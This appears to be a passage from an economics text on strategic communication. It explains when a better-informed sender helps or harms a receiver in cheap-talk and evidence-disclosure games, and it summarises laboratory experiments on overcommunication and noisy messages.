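So far, the sender has known the rules of the garbling, though not the outcome. The receiver can do much better if he keeps the rules secret, as he does with Ivanov and Sam's two gauges, one showing the state and the other 1 minus the state.

If the engineer misreports the reading by d, her expected loss rises from b² to b² + d², so she tells the truth whatever her bias b. With a bias of 0.126, her loss is 0.0159, less than the 0.0214 she gets with the four-signal filter, and the receiver's loss is zero.

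The same trick works with the innkeeper, who wants the driver to come whether or not the pass is open. Suppose she sees only a green or red lamp, not the road, and the driver has secretly tossed a coin to decide which colour means "open". As far as she knows, he is equally likely to drive up whichever colour she reports, so she has no reason to lie. If she tells the truth, he drives exactly when the pass is open and gets 1/2.

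She has no reason to tell the truth either, but he can give her one. Suppose the lamp has ten colours, and he secretly picks one to mean "open" and another to mean "closed". If she names a colour he didn't pick, he knows she is lying and stays home. He comes up the road half the time if she reports honestly, but only one time in 18 if she lies, because she has a one-in-nine chance of guessing the other colour in use, and that colour is equally likely to mean "open" or "closed".

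In Krähmer's *Information Design and Strategic Communication* (2021), the receiver randomizes secretly over tests. Because only he knows which test he used, he can check whether the sender's report is consistent with it. This gives him virtually the same payoff as if he knew the state himself, even when the conflict of interest is large.

This requires a lot of control over what the sender learns. The mayor has to design the gauge and hide its setting, but still depend on the engineer to read it. She must have no other information about the damage. If she could see even which half of the scale it was in, she could work out which gauge she had, and so the exact state. If she later sees how much he spends, she can work out the setting, so he has to choose a new one for the next road. The reading must not give the setting away either. If slight damage were more common than severe, a low reading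 would suggest that the gauge showed the true state, and she would gain by exaggerating a little. He would then need a different pair of gauges.

The receiver can also control when the sender learns information. In papers from 2014 and 2015, Ivanov let the receiver release information to the sender in stages, with talk in between, which greatly increased how much she revealed. A later note, *Dynamic cheap talk with static informational control*, points out that these schemes require the receiver to change her information during the conversation. It shows that in the uniform model with a small enough bias, he can learn the exact state by controlling only her first signal, which he sets up before anyone speaks. She knows the exact state by the end of the second period, whatever she has reported, so he doesn't have to keep her ignorant permanently.

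## When a better-informed sender does no harm

The art dealer's extra knowledge did harm because it let her identify pieces that she wanted to sell but the collector didn't want to buy. Theorists have found several kinds of game in which extra knowledge can't do harm, though a small change to the game often brings the harm back.

### Shared interests

If the sender and the receiver have the same payoffs, like the driver and his friend at the pass, honest reporting is an equilibrium, because the action that is best for the receiver given the sender's signal is also best for the sender. In that equilibrium, each gets the payoff that one person would get by seeing the signal and choosing the action. By Blackwell's argument, a better signal can't lower that payoff.

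Giving the sender better information can do harm even if the players agree on what to do after each signal she can see now. In Green's two-state example, they agreed after both of her signals but disagreed once one of those signals split in two.

A better-informed sender can do harm even when the two sides' interests are almost identical, although any harm is then small. When the town engineer's bias was 0.01, the mayor lost about a hundred times as much if the engineer knew the damage exactly as if she knew only which of 50 equal cells it was in, but the larger loss was still only 0.0033.

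### A sender who wants the same thing in every state

The innkeeper and the grant applicant have transparent motives, because their preferences over the receiver's actions don't depend on the state. Whitmeyer (2023), in *A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver*, proved that when such a sender's signal improves in Blackwell's sense, neither the receiver's best equilibrium payoff nor his worst can fall. The result for the worst payoff is easy to prove in ordinary cheap talk, because the receiver's worst equilibrium is babbling, and his payoff from babbling doesn't depend on what the sender knows.

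An example from *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives* (Lipnowski and Ravid, 2020) shows how the rest of the proof works. A think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms. One is good and the other is bad, and each is equally likely to be the good one. The think tank gets 2 if he passes reform 2, 1 if he passes reform 1, and 0 if he passes neither. Suppose a good reform is worth 1 to him and a bad one −3, so he needs to be at least 3/4 sure that a reform is good before he passes it.

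Suppose first that the think tank has a study that picks out the good reform 80% of the time. It can't report the result honestly, because if the lawmaker believed its reports, it would always claim that the study favoured reform 2. In the lawmaker's best equilibrium, the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever the study favours it, and also one time in 11 when the study favours reform 1. When it recommends reform 2, the lawmaker is exactly 3/4 sure that reform 2 is the good one, and he passes it half the time. When it recommends reform 1, he always passes it. His average payoff is 1/11.

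Now suppose the think tank learns for certain which reform is good. Whitmeyer's proof shows that the old equilibrium outcome is still possible:

1. Both recommendations were worth 1 to the think tank, or it would always have made the better one.
2. It can imitate the old study by privately mixing up the two reforms one time in five, and then recommend what it would have recommended before.
3. It is willing to do this because each recommendation is still worth 1 to it, whatever the truth is.
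4. In each state, the lawmaker hears each recommendation as often as before, so he responds as before.

The better information also makes a new equilibrium possible. In it, the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and one time in three when it isn't, and the lawmaker's average payoff rises to 1/3.

The proof fails for the art dealer because her motives depend on the state. When she knew only whether a piece was an original, she strictly preferred not to sell fakes. Once she can recognise a good fake, she is no longer willing to report as she did before.

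A better-informed sender can do harm even if her payoff depends only slightly on the state. In the four-state game with the actions "left" and "right", a fully informed sender's advice was worthless, but the receiver got 1 in every state if the sender knew only which pair of states they were in. The sender got 1 for the action she wanted, but the receiver's results would be the same if the sender got only a millionth. If the sender got nothing, she would have transparent motives, and the receiver could get 1 in every state however much the sender knew.

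The theorem also covers only the sender's information. In Whitmeyer's earlier example, a public report harmed the foundation even though the grant applicant had transparent motives.

### What the sender gets

Whitmeyer's argument also implies that learning more cannot lower the sender's best equilibrium payoff in cheap talk, because every old equilibrium outcome is still possible. But the players may settle on a new equilibrium that is worse for her. Suppose a civil servant advises the same lawmaker and wants no reform. She gets 1 if he passes neither and 0 if he passes either. If she knows nothing, he passes neither and she gets 1. If she knows which reform is good, she could still babble and get 1, but telling him the truth is also an equilibrium. Either message then leads to a reform, so lying gains her nothing, and he can treat silence as one of the two messages. This equilibrium is the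 best one for him, and it raises his payoff from 0 to 1 while lowering hers from 1 to 0.

Lipnowski and Ravid found a simple way to calculate the highest payoff that a sender with transparent motives can get. Any rule for informing the receiver, even one the sender would not want to follow, guarantees the sender the value of the message that is worth least to her. If that value is higher than her payoff from babbling, she can get it in equilibrium by making her more profitable messages less informative until they are worth no more than the worst one. No equilibrium gives her more than the best such rule guarantees.

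If the think tank always told the truth, its messages would be worth 1 and 2 to it, so it can get 1, the lower of the two. To get more, it would have to make the lawmaker at least 3/4 sure of reform 2 after every message. It can't, because the probability he puts on reform 2 must average 1/2 across messages.

We can also show the result by plotting the sender's payoff against the probability the receiver assigns to reform 2. The payoff is 1 below 1/4, 0 between 1/4 and 3/4, and 2 from 3/4 upwards. With commitment, she can reach any point on a straight line between two points of this graph, which gives her up to 5/3 when the reforms are equally likely to be good. In cheap talk she can use only horizontal lines, because every message she sends must give her the same payoff. Lipnowski and Ravid call the resulting upper limit the quasiconcave envelope.

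Some of the sender's knowledge may go unused. In another example, a broker knows an investor's ideal holding of an asset exactly, and she earns a fee proportional to how much the investor trades. If he starts with the average ideal holding, then in the best equilibrium for both, she tells him only whether his ideal is above or below the median. She would do just as well if she knew only which side of the median it was on.

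Equilibria that rely on indifference can be fragile. Suppose the think tank gets 1.99 from reform 2 when that reform is the good one, but still gets 2 when it is the bad one. If the think tank is willing to recommend reform 2 when that reform is good, it strictly prefers to recommend reform 2 when that reform is bad. It would then never recommend reform 1 when reform 1 is good, so the lawmaker passes neither reform in any equilibrium. Utgoff (2005) explains in *Credible Signaling in the “Letter of Recommendation” Game* that Green and Stokey set aside most equilibria with random choices because small changes in payoffs can change the strategies drastically.

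### A sender with only two signals

Green found that, whatever the players' interests, giving the sender a signal that is more informative in Blackwell's sense cannot hurt the receiver if two conditions hold. The receiver can commit to a response, possibly random, for each report, and the sender's old and new signals each have only two possible values. The result holds for any number of states and actions.

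The receiver's best plan under the old signal has one response for each report. If the sender reports honestly, she prefers the first response after the first old value and the second response after the second. Each old value is a mixture of the two new ones, so her preferences after the old values are averages of her preferences after the new ones. The first old value contains relatively more of the first new one. She can therefore have these preferences after the old values only if she prefers the first response after the first new value and the second response after the second. So she still reports honestly under the new signal if the receiver keeps the same plan.

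The receiver's preferences must follow the same pattern, because otherwise he would have done better by responding the same way to both reports. He therefore gains when the new signal leads to the wrong response less often.

The example of the plant manager and the safety regulator shows the effect of commitment. The manager's alarm has two possible values, whether it is imperfect or perfect. Without commitment, she stops reporting faults once the alarm is perfect, and the regulator's average payoff falls from −0.67 to −1.2. If he can commit to ordering repairs instead of closing the plant, she reports every fault. His average payoff is then −0.6, and hers rises from −0.27 to −0.2.

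The regulator can do even better by promising to close the plant with probability 3/7 after an alarm and to order repairs otherwise. A manager with a faulty plant then expects −4 whether she reports it or hides it, so she is just willing to report. The promise raises the regulator's average payoff to −0.34 but lowers the manager's to −0.8, so Green's condition doesn't protect the sender. Postlewaite's comment on Green's paper shows that better information can help or hurt either player in any combination. The sender can't avoid harm by ignoring what she learns, because the receiver chooses his plan knowing that she has the information.

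If the new signal has a third possible value, the sender may prefer either response after seeing that value, whatever the receiver wants. This happened in Green's example of the split signal. If the receiver can't commit, Green and Stokey's general warning about better information still applies.

### Evidence that she can hide but not forge

So far the sender could say anything. Now suppose the sender is a road contractor who has photographs of the damage half the time. He can show them to the mayor or claim to have none, but he can't forge them. The mayor knows that the contractor wants as much spending as possible, whatever the damage, and so learns nothing from his word alone.

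But the mayor can learn from the photographs, because the contractor produces them if they show serious damage. If the contractor produces nothing, the mayor suspects he is hiding something but can't be sure, so the mayor spends somewhat less than the average amount. The next comparison is between photographs of different precision, with the damage equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| What the contractor can learn | Spending if he shows nothing | Mayor's loss |
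|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.0833 |
| Which half | 0.4167 | 0.0625 |
| Which quarter | 0.4167 | 0.0586 |
| The exact state | 0.4142 | 0.0572 |

Each improvement in the engineer's information helps the mayor here, although finer information sometimes made cheap talk less useful. In *Information Transmission in Voluntary Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Weksler (2023) prove that the receiver's payoff can't fall when any piece of the sender's evidence becomes more informative in Blackwell's sense. Their result covers a large class of games in which the sender always wants a higher action and can hide evidence but not forge it. She may have several pieces of evidence, and which ones she has may depend on the state.

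Their proof uses a result by Sergiu Hart, Ilan Kremer and Motty Perry, who showed that a receiver in such games gains nothing from committing to a response for each piece of evidence, so we can work out his equilibrium payoff as if he could commit. Suppose the contractor's photographs used to show only which half of the scale the damage was in, and now show the exact damage. The mayor could commit to spending 0.75 whenever he is shown a photograph of damage in the upper half, and 0.4167 otherwise. The contractor would have no reason to change what he shows, and the mayor would lose 0.0625, as before. His best commitment must do at least as well as this one, so the equilibrium must too.

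In more complicated games, copying the old outcome may require the receiver to respond randomly. Lichtig and Weksler replace the random response with its average, which the receiver likes at least as much because he dislikes risk. They show that the sender still has no reason to hide anything.

The result applies to the equilibrium in which the sender shows her evidence whenever hiding it gains her nothing. It covers better evidence, but not always *more* evidence. In an example adapted from Lichtig and Weksler, three kinds of firm, worth 0, 6 and 7, are equally likely, and each has a certificate that no other kind has. An investor who sees the certificate knows exactly what the firm is worth. If every firm also gets the certificate for firms worth 6, firms worth 0 show only that one and hide their own, so the investor values a firm that shows only that certificate at 3. He learns less even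 though the firms have more to show. If the shared certificate also stated whether the firm was worth anything, firms worth 0 could no longer use it this way. Giving the sender more evidence does no harm if her chance of getting each piece doesn't depend on the state or on what else she has.

Secret learning is also less of a problem than in cheap talk. Lichtig and Weksler apply their result to a model in which the sender secretly chooses a test and can hide the result. If the available tests can be ranked from less to more informative, she chooses the most informative one, because she can show its good results and hide the bad ones. That test is also best for the receiver.

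### When showing evidence costs something

These results assume that showing evidence is free. Suppose the contractor always has photographs, but certifying them costs him as much as 0.4 of spending is worth to him. If the photographs show the exact damage, he certifies them only when it is above 0.8. The mayor spends 0.4 when shown nothing, so certifying lesser damage wouldn't raise spending enough to cover the cost. The mayor's loss is 0.0427. If the photographs show only which half of the scale the damage is in, the mayor spends 0.75 when shown the upper half and 0.25 when shown nothing. This difference of 0.5 is more than enough to cover the cost, so the contractor certifies all photographs of the upper half, and the mayor's loss falls to 0.0208. Lichtig and Weksler cite a 2018 model by Harbaugh and Rasmusen in which coarse grades can help the receiver for the same reason.

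*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that the receiver can also be worse off with more senders or better outside information if the senders have to pay to disclose what they know. Suppose an inventor's device has a 50% chance of working, and her test of it is right 80% of the time. Her payoff is the probability that an investor assigns to the device working, minus 0.55 if she publishes the test.

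If the test is favourable, publishing it makes the investor 80% sure that the device works. If he expects her to publish favourable results and sees nothing, he is only 20% sure. The difference of 0.6 is worth the cost of publishing, so she publishes in his best equilibrium.

Now suppose the investor will also see an independent review that is right 70% of the time. An inventor with a favourable test expects a favourable review with probability 0.62. If she hides her test, the review will on average raise his estimate from 0.2 to 0.265. Publishing now gains her only 0.535, less than it costs, so she doesn't publish. The investor therefore sees only the review, which is less accurate than her test, which is right 80% of the time.

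Kartik and colleagues prove the general principle behind this. When two people disagree about the chance of something, each expects new information to bring the other's estimate closer to their own, and better information to bring it closer still. A sender who hides good news to save money knows that the receiver is too pessimistic, so she expects other sources to correct his estimate at no cost to her. A second sender can have the same effect as the review, even if the two senders want opposite things. Making a sender more likely to have evidence would help the receiver if she were the only sender, but it may leave him worse off when there are two.

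If disclosure is free, a sender who is indifferent between showing and hiding her evidence agrees with the estimate the receiver forms when she shows nothing. She doesn't expect other sources to raise or lower that estimate, so they don't change what she does, and the receiver gains from having them. If hiding evidence is costly, for instance because she may be fined, she hides it only when silence leaves the receiver too optimistic. She then expects other sources to lower his estimate, so she discloses more.

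A receiver who can run his own test may have to consider how it affects what the sender discloses. In *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games*, Lichtig and Mass (2024) study a receiver who chooses a test, which the sender sees before deciding whether to disclose. The most informative test available is deterministic, but the best test for the receiver is partly random, because he also has to consider the sender's incentive to disclose.

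## How people play these games in experiments

The art dealer's expertise spoils the sale because she would use it to mislead the collector and he expects her to. If people were more honest or more trusting, the sender's extra information might do less harm. Experimenters have tested both assumptions by paying students to play cheap-talk games.

### More truth than the theory allows

*An experimental study of strategic information transmission* (Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji, 1995) reports the first test of Crawford and Sobel's main predictions. States and actions were numbered from 1 to 4, and a sender could name any unbroken range of states. In each session, four senders and four receivers played twelve rounds, changing partners at random. As the bias grew, messages became less informative and actions matched the state less often, although the drop in matches was weak between neighbouring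 levels of bias.

The design made it hard to tell which equilibrium people were playing, because a receiver who learns nothing is indifferent between actions 2 and 3. If he happens to choose 2 on hearing "2" and 3 on hearing "3", his choices look like those of a receiver who believes the sender.

Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, avoided this problem by using the states 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and every whole-number action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned 110 points minus ten times the 1.4th power of his error. The sender's payoff had the same form, but her ideal action was higher than his by the bias. The three main sessions had 28, 32 and 32 students, mostly undergraduates at UCLA, and no two students were paired more than once. The next comparison shows how closely messages and actions followed the state, on a scale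 where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. Its predictions are for the most informative equilibrium.

| Bias | State and message, predicted | State and message, observed | State and action, predicted | State and action, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.39 | 0 | 0.21 |

As the theory predicts, messages became less informative when the bias grew. But at every bias except the smallest, they contained more information than any equilibrium allows, which experimenters call overcommunication.

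At a bias of 4, where babbling is the only equilibrium, receivers did worse than if they had ignored the messages. They averaged 65.8 points, while always choosing 5 would have earned them 71.6. Senders averaged 36.9 points instead of the predicted 29.5. Receivers trusted the messages too much. For example, more than half of all messages were "9", and the average state when senders sent that message was 6.0, but receivers responded with an average action of 6.6. In one session of 31 rounds at this bias, believing every message would have earned a receiver 58.2 points per round, and the best response to senders' actual behavior would have earned 76.6.

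Later experiments also found that senders reveal too much. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in their survey *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), with states, messages and actions from 1 to 5 and a bias of 0, 1 or 2. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, repeated this experiment in Taiwan with similar results. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that overcommunication and exaggeration both persist when senders write their own text instead of choosing from a list of numbers, and that this freedom benefits senders more than receivers.

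### Limited reasoning or a dislike of lying

One explanation, which economists call level-k reasoning, is that people think only a step or two ahead. In this account, the simplest sender tells the truth and the simplest receiver believes her. A sender one step up expects to be believed, so at a bias of 4 she adds 4 to the state, saying "5" when it is 1, "7" when it is 3, and "9" otherwise. A receiver one step up anticipates this and takes "5" to mean 1. A sender two steps up expects such a receiver and always says "9".

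Cai and Wang sorted the 32 students in the 31-round session by which of these rules they followed at least 60% of the time. As senders, two told the truth, eight exaggerated by one step, ten always said "9", and four gave the best response to how receivers actually behaved. The other eight fitted no rule. Much of the extra information therefore came from predictable exaggeration, and only a little from honesty. When senders said "5", the state was 1 in 44% of cases and 5 in only 29%.

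The other explanation is that some people dislike lying and will give up points to avoid it. In this session that meant giving up a lot, since a truthful sender could expect 22.8 points per round and the best liar 50.3. Wang, Spezio and Camerer also tracked their senders' eyes and found that pupils dilated more when the deception was larger. According to the survey, this could mean that senders felt guilty or that lying took mental effort, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right.

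Other evidence favours limited reasoning. When Hsieh and Wang's students played a simpler version with only three states, their behaviour came closer to equilibrium. Simplifying a game should help people who find it hard to think through, but there is no obvious reason it should make honest people lie. The survey also reports on an experiment where senders could send vague messages. In a statistical model that allowed for both causes, both played a part, but limited reasoning mattered more. People also aren't always too honest. In *Can there be a market for cheap-talk information?*, subjects passed on poor information even when this earned them nothing, and those who did tended to show envy in another game.

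Cai and Wang saw no sign that students learned to play the equilibrium over 31 rounds. In a longer experiment, however, most of the honesty disappeared over time unless the experimenters added noise to the messages.

### Adding noise to messages

In theory, noise that garbles a sender's messages can make her more truthful. Blume, Lai and Lim at first doubted that a laboratory experiment would show this, because noise can improve little if people already communicate well without it. In an earlier experiment by Blume, DeJong, Kim and Sprinkle, with incentives much like those in the carrier-pigeon example, some senders who wanted to be recognised succeeded every time in the last five of 40 rounds, although no equilibrium allowed it.

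In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) then ran the test with 456 students in Hong Kong. The payoffs follow the same pattern as those of the trading post's manager and owner, so the same names fit here, though the students saw only letters. The sender's payoff comes first.

| Demand | Expand | Keep | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 110, 120 | 60, 100 | 10, 0 |
| Weak | 80, 0 | 130, 90 | 10, 120 |

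Strong and weak demand were equally likely. Students kept the same role for 60 rounds and changed partners at random. In some sessions messages arrived as sent. In the others, a computer passed on every "weak" message but changed half of the "strong" ones to "weak", and everyone knew this.

Without noise, babbling is the only equilibrium outcome. The receiver keeps the post, and each player averages 95. With noise, honest reporting is also an equilibrium. A sender with weak demand gets 130 by admitting it. If she claims demand is strong, the receiver expands half the time, and she averages only 105. On average, honest reporting gives the sender 107.5 and the receiver 100.

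| | No noise, first 10 rounds | No noise, last 10 | Noise, first 10 | Noise, last 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who admit weak demand | 39% | 12% | 79% | 75% |
| Receivers who expand on hearing "strong" | 48% | 13% | 83% | 68% |
| Sender's average payoff | 80.5 | 80.9 | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| Receiver's average payoff | 84.7 | 85.6 | 90.0 | 90.4 |

Without noise, students started out fairly honest and fairly trusting, but most of them stopped being honest or trusting. With noise, most senders told the truth throughout. By the end, senders and receivers each earned about 5 points more with noise than without it. This matches the gain the theory predicts for receivers, but is less than half the gain it predicts for senders.

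Neither senders nor receivers played especially well. Even with noise, receivers earned less than the 95 they would have got by ignoring every message and keeping the post. When they received "weak" through the noisy channel, 23% of them closed the post. No belief about the sender's strategy can justify that choice, because too many of those messages had been sent as "strong". A quarter of senders with weak demand lied, although lying cost them money. Blume and colleagues suggest that about a fifth of the students played as if there were no noise.

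### The missing experiment

Cai and Wang ran one session, with 48 students, in which the sender saw an imperfect signal. The signal was the true state nine times in ten, and otherwise it was one of the five states drawn at random. Messages followed the signal about as closely as they followed the state in the main sessions, with a correlation of 0.35 at a bias of 4.

This session tested whether receivers trust senders because they seem like experts, and the result suggests that they don't. It didn't test whether a less informed sender gives better advice. Losses were proportional to the error, so the best action after a signal was the one that matched it. The sender had the same reason to exaggerate as before, and the theory predicted no change in how closely her messages followed what she saw.

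None of these experiments limits what the sender knows or gives the receiver information of his own. Cai and Wang's main design would be well suited to testing a filter on the sender's information. At a bias of 2, a fully informed sender can credibly say only whether the state is 1. If she instead saw only whether the state was below 4, she would report this honestly. Her predicted payoff would rise from 72.4 to 79.5, and the receiver's from 87.4 to 95.4. The students who played this game with fully informed senders averaged 75.0 and 83.7, so even with excess honesty they didn't come close to the payoffs predicted with the filter.

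The trading-post game would work too, with a sender who notices strong demand only half the time.

### Commitment and proof

*Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2017) reports preliminary results from an experiment that varied the sender's power to commit. A computer drew a ball from an urn with one red and two blue balls. The receiver won $2 by guessing the colour, and the sender won $2 if the receiver guessed red. The sender first chose a rule for what to say about each colour, which the receiver saw. Then, with a known probability, the sender could see the ball and secretly change the message. The 384 subjects played 25 rounds each.

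In some sessions the sender could say anything, while in others she could only tell the truth or say nothing. The correlations between the ball and the guess in the last 15 rounds were as follows.

| Chance that the rule is binding | 20% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any message allowed, predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Any message allowed, observed | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Truth or silence, predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
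| Truth or silence, observed | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

As predicted, commitment made unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable ones less so, but both effects were smaller than expected. When messages are verifiable and commitment is weak, a sender who says nothing about the ball arouses suspicion, so the receiver learns its colour. With commitment, a sender can promise to stay silent about every red ball and half the blue ones, which gives the receiver reason to guess red when she says nothing.

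The most direct evidence that senders exploit what they know comes from the sessions with free talk and an 80% binding rule. A receiver who drew the right conclusions from the rules senders announced would have achieved a correlation of 0.43. When senders could revise their messages after seeing the ball, they behaved just as the innkeeper would, and the correlation fell to zero.

### How many honest sellers the collector needs

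Honesty can make full knowledge useful again in the art sale, where the collector gains 1 from an original and loses 5 on a fake. Suppose a share h of fully informed dealers always tell the truth, while the rest also call good fakes originals. The collector can't tell which kind of dealer he faces. For every original that he hears called an original, there are 1 − h good fakes, so he is willing to buy only if

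1 − 5(1 − h) ≥ 0

This requires h to be at least 4/5. If fewer than 80% of dealers are honest, he refuses to buy and even the honest ones can't sell their originals.

If 90% of expert dealers are honest, sales go ahead, and the average payoff is 1/6 for the collector and 0.37 for the dealers. If dealers know only whether a piece is an original, each side gets 1/3, however few dealers are honest. The collector therefore still prefers the less informed dealers unless every expert is honest, but the dealers as a group now do better as experts.

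The dealer's limited reasoning doesn't help the receiver. When messages lie on a scale, a sender who exaggerates by one step still reveals some information. But a dealer who reasons only one step beyond honesty already calls good fakes originals, just as a perfectly strategic dealer would.

The students in these experiments were much less honest than the threshold requires. The threshold is almost the same in the trading-post game without noise, where a receiver who hears "strong" should expand only if at least seven in nine senders with weak demand admit it. The actual share was 39% at first and 12% at the end. Only two of Cai and Wang's 32 senders were consistently truthful.

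The buyer needs less honesty when fakes cost him less. If he loses F on a good fake, with F above 1, he needs an honest share of at least 1 − 1/F. In the variant where a good fake costs him 1.5, that is one third, so the students' honesty would have been enough to save the sale early on but not later.

The survey also describes a market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz that resembles the art sale. Sellers knew whether an asset was of low, medium or high quality, and buyers made offers. In theory, no trade should have taken place, whether or not sellers could talk. But there were more sales when sellers could talk, mainly because buyers believed exaggerated claims. Buyers often paid more than the asset was worth.

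If a share g of collectors believe whatever an expert dealer tells them and the others refuse to buy, she earns an average of 2g/3 and each believer loses an average of 4/3. She does better as an expert than as a novice if more than half of collectors are believers. In the trading-post game without noise, 48% of receivers acted on the word "strong" in the first ten rounds, and 13% did in the last ten.
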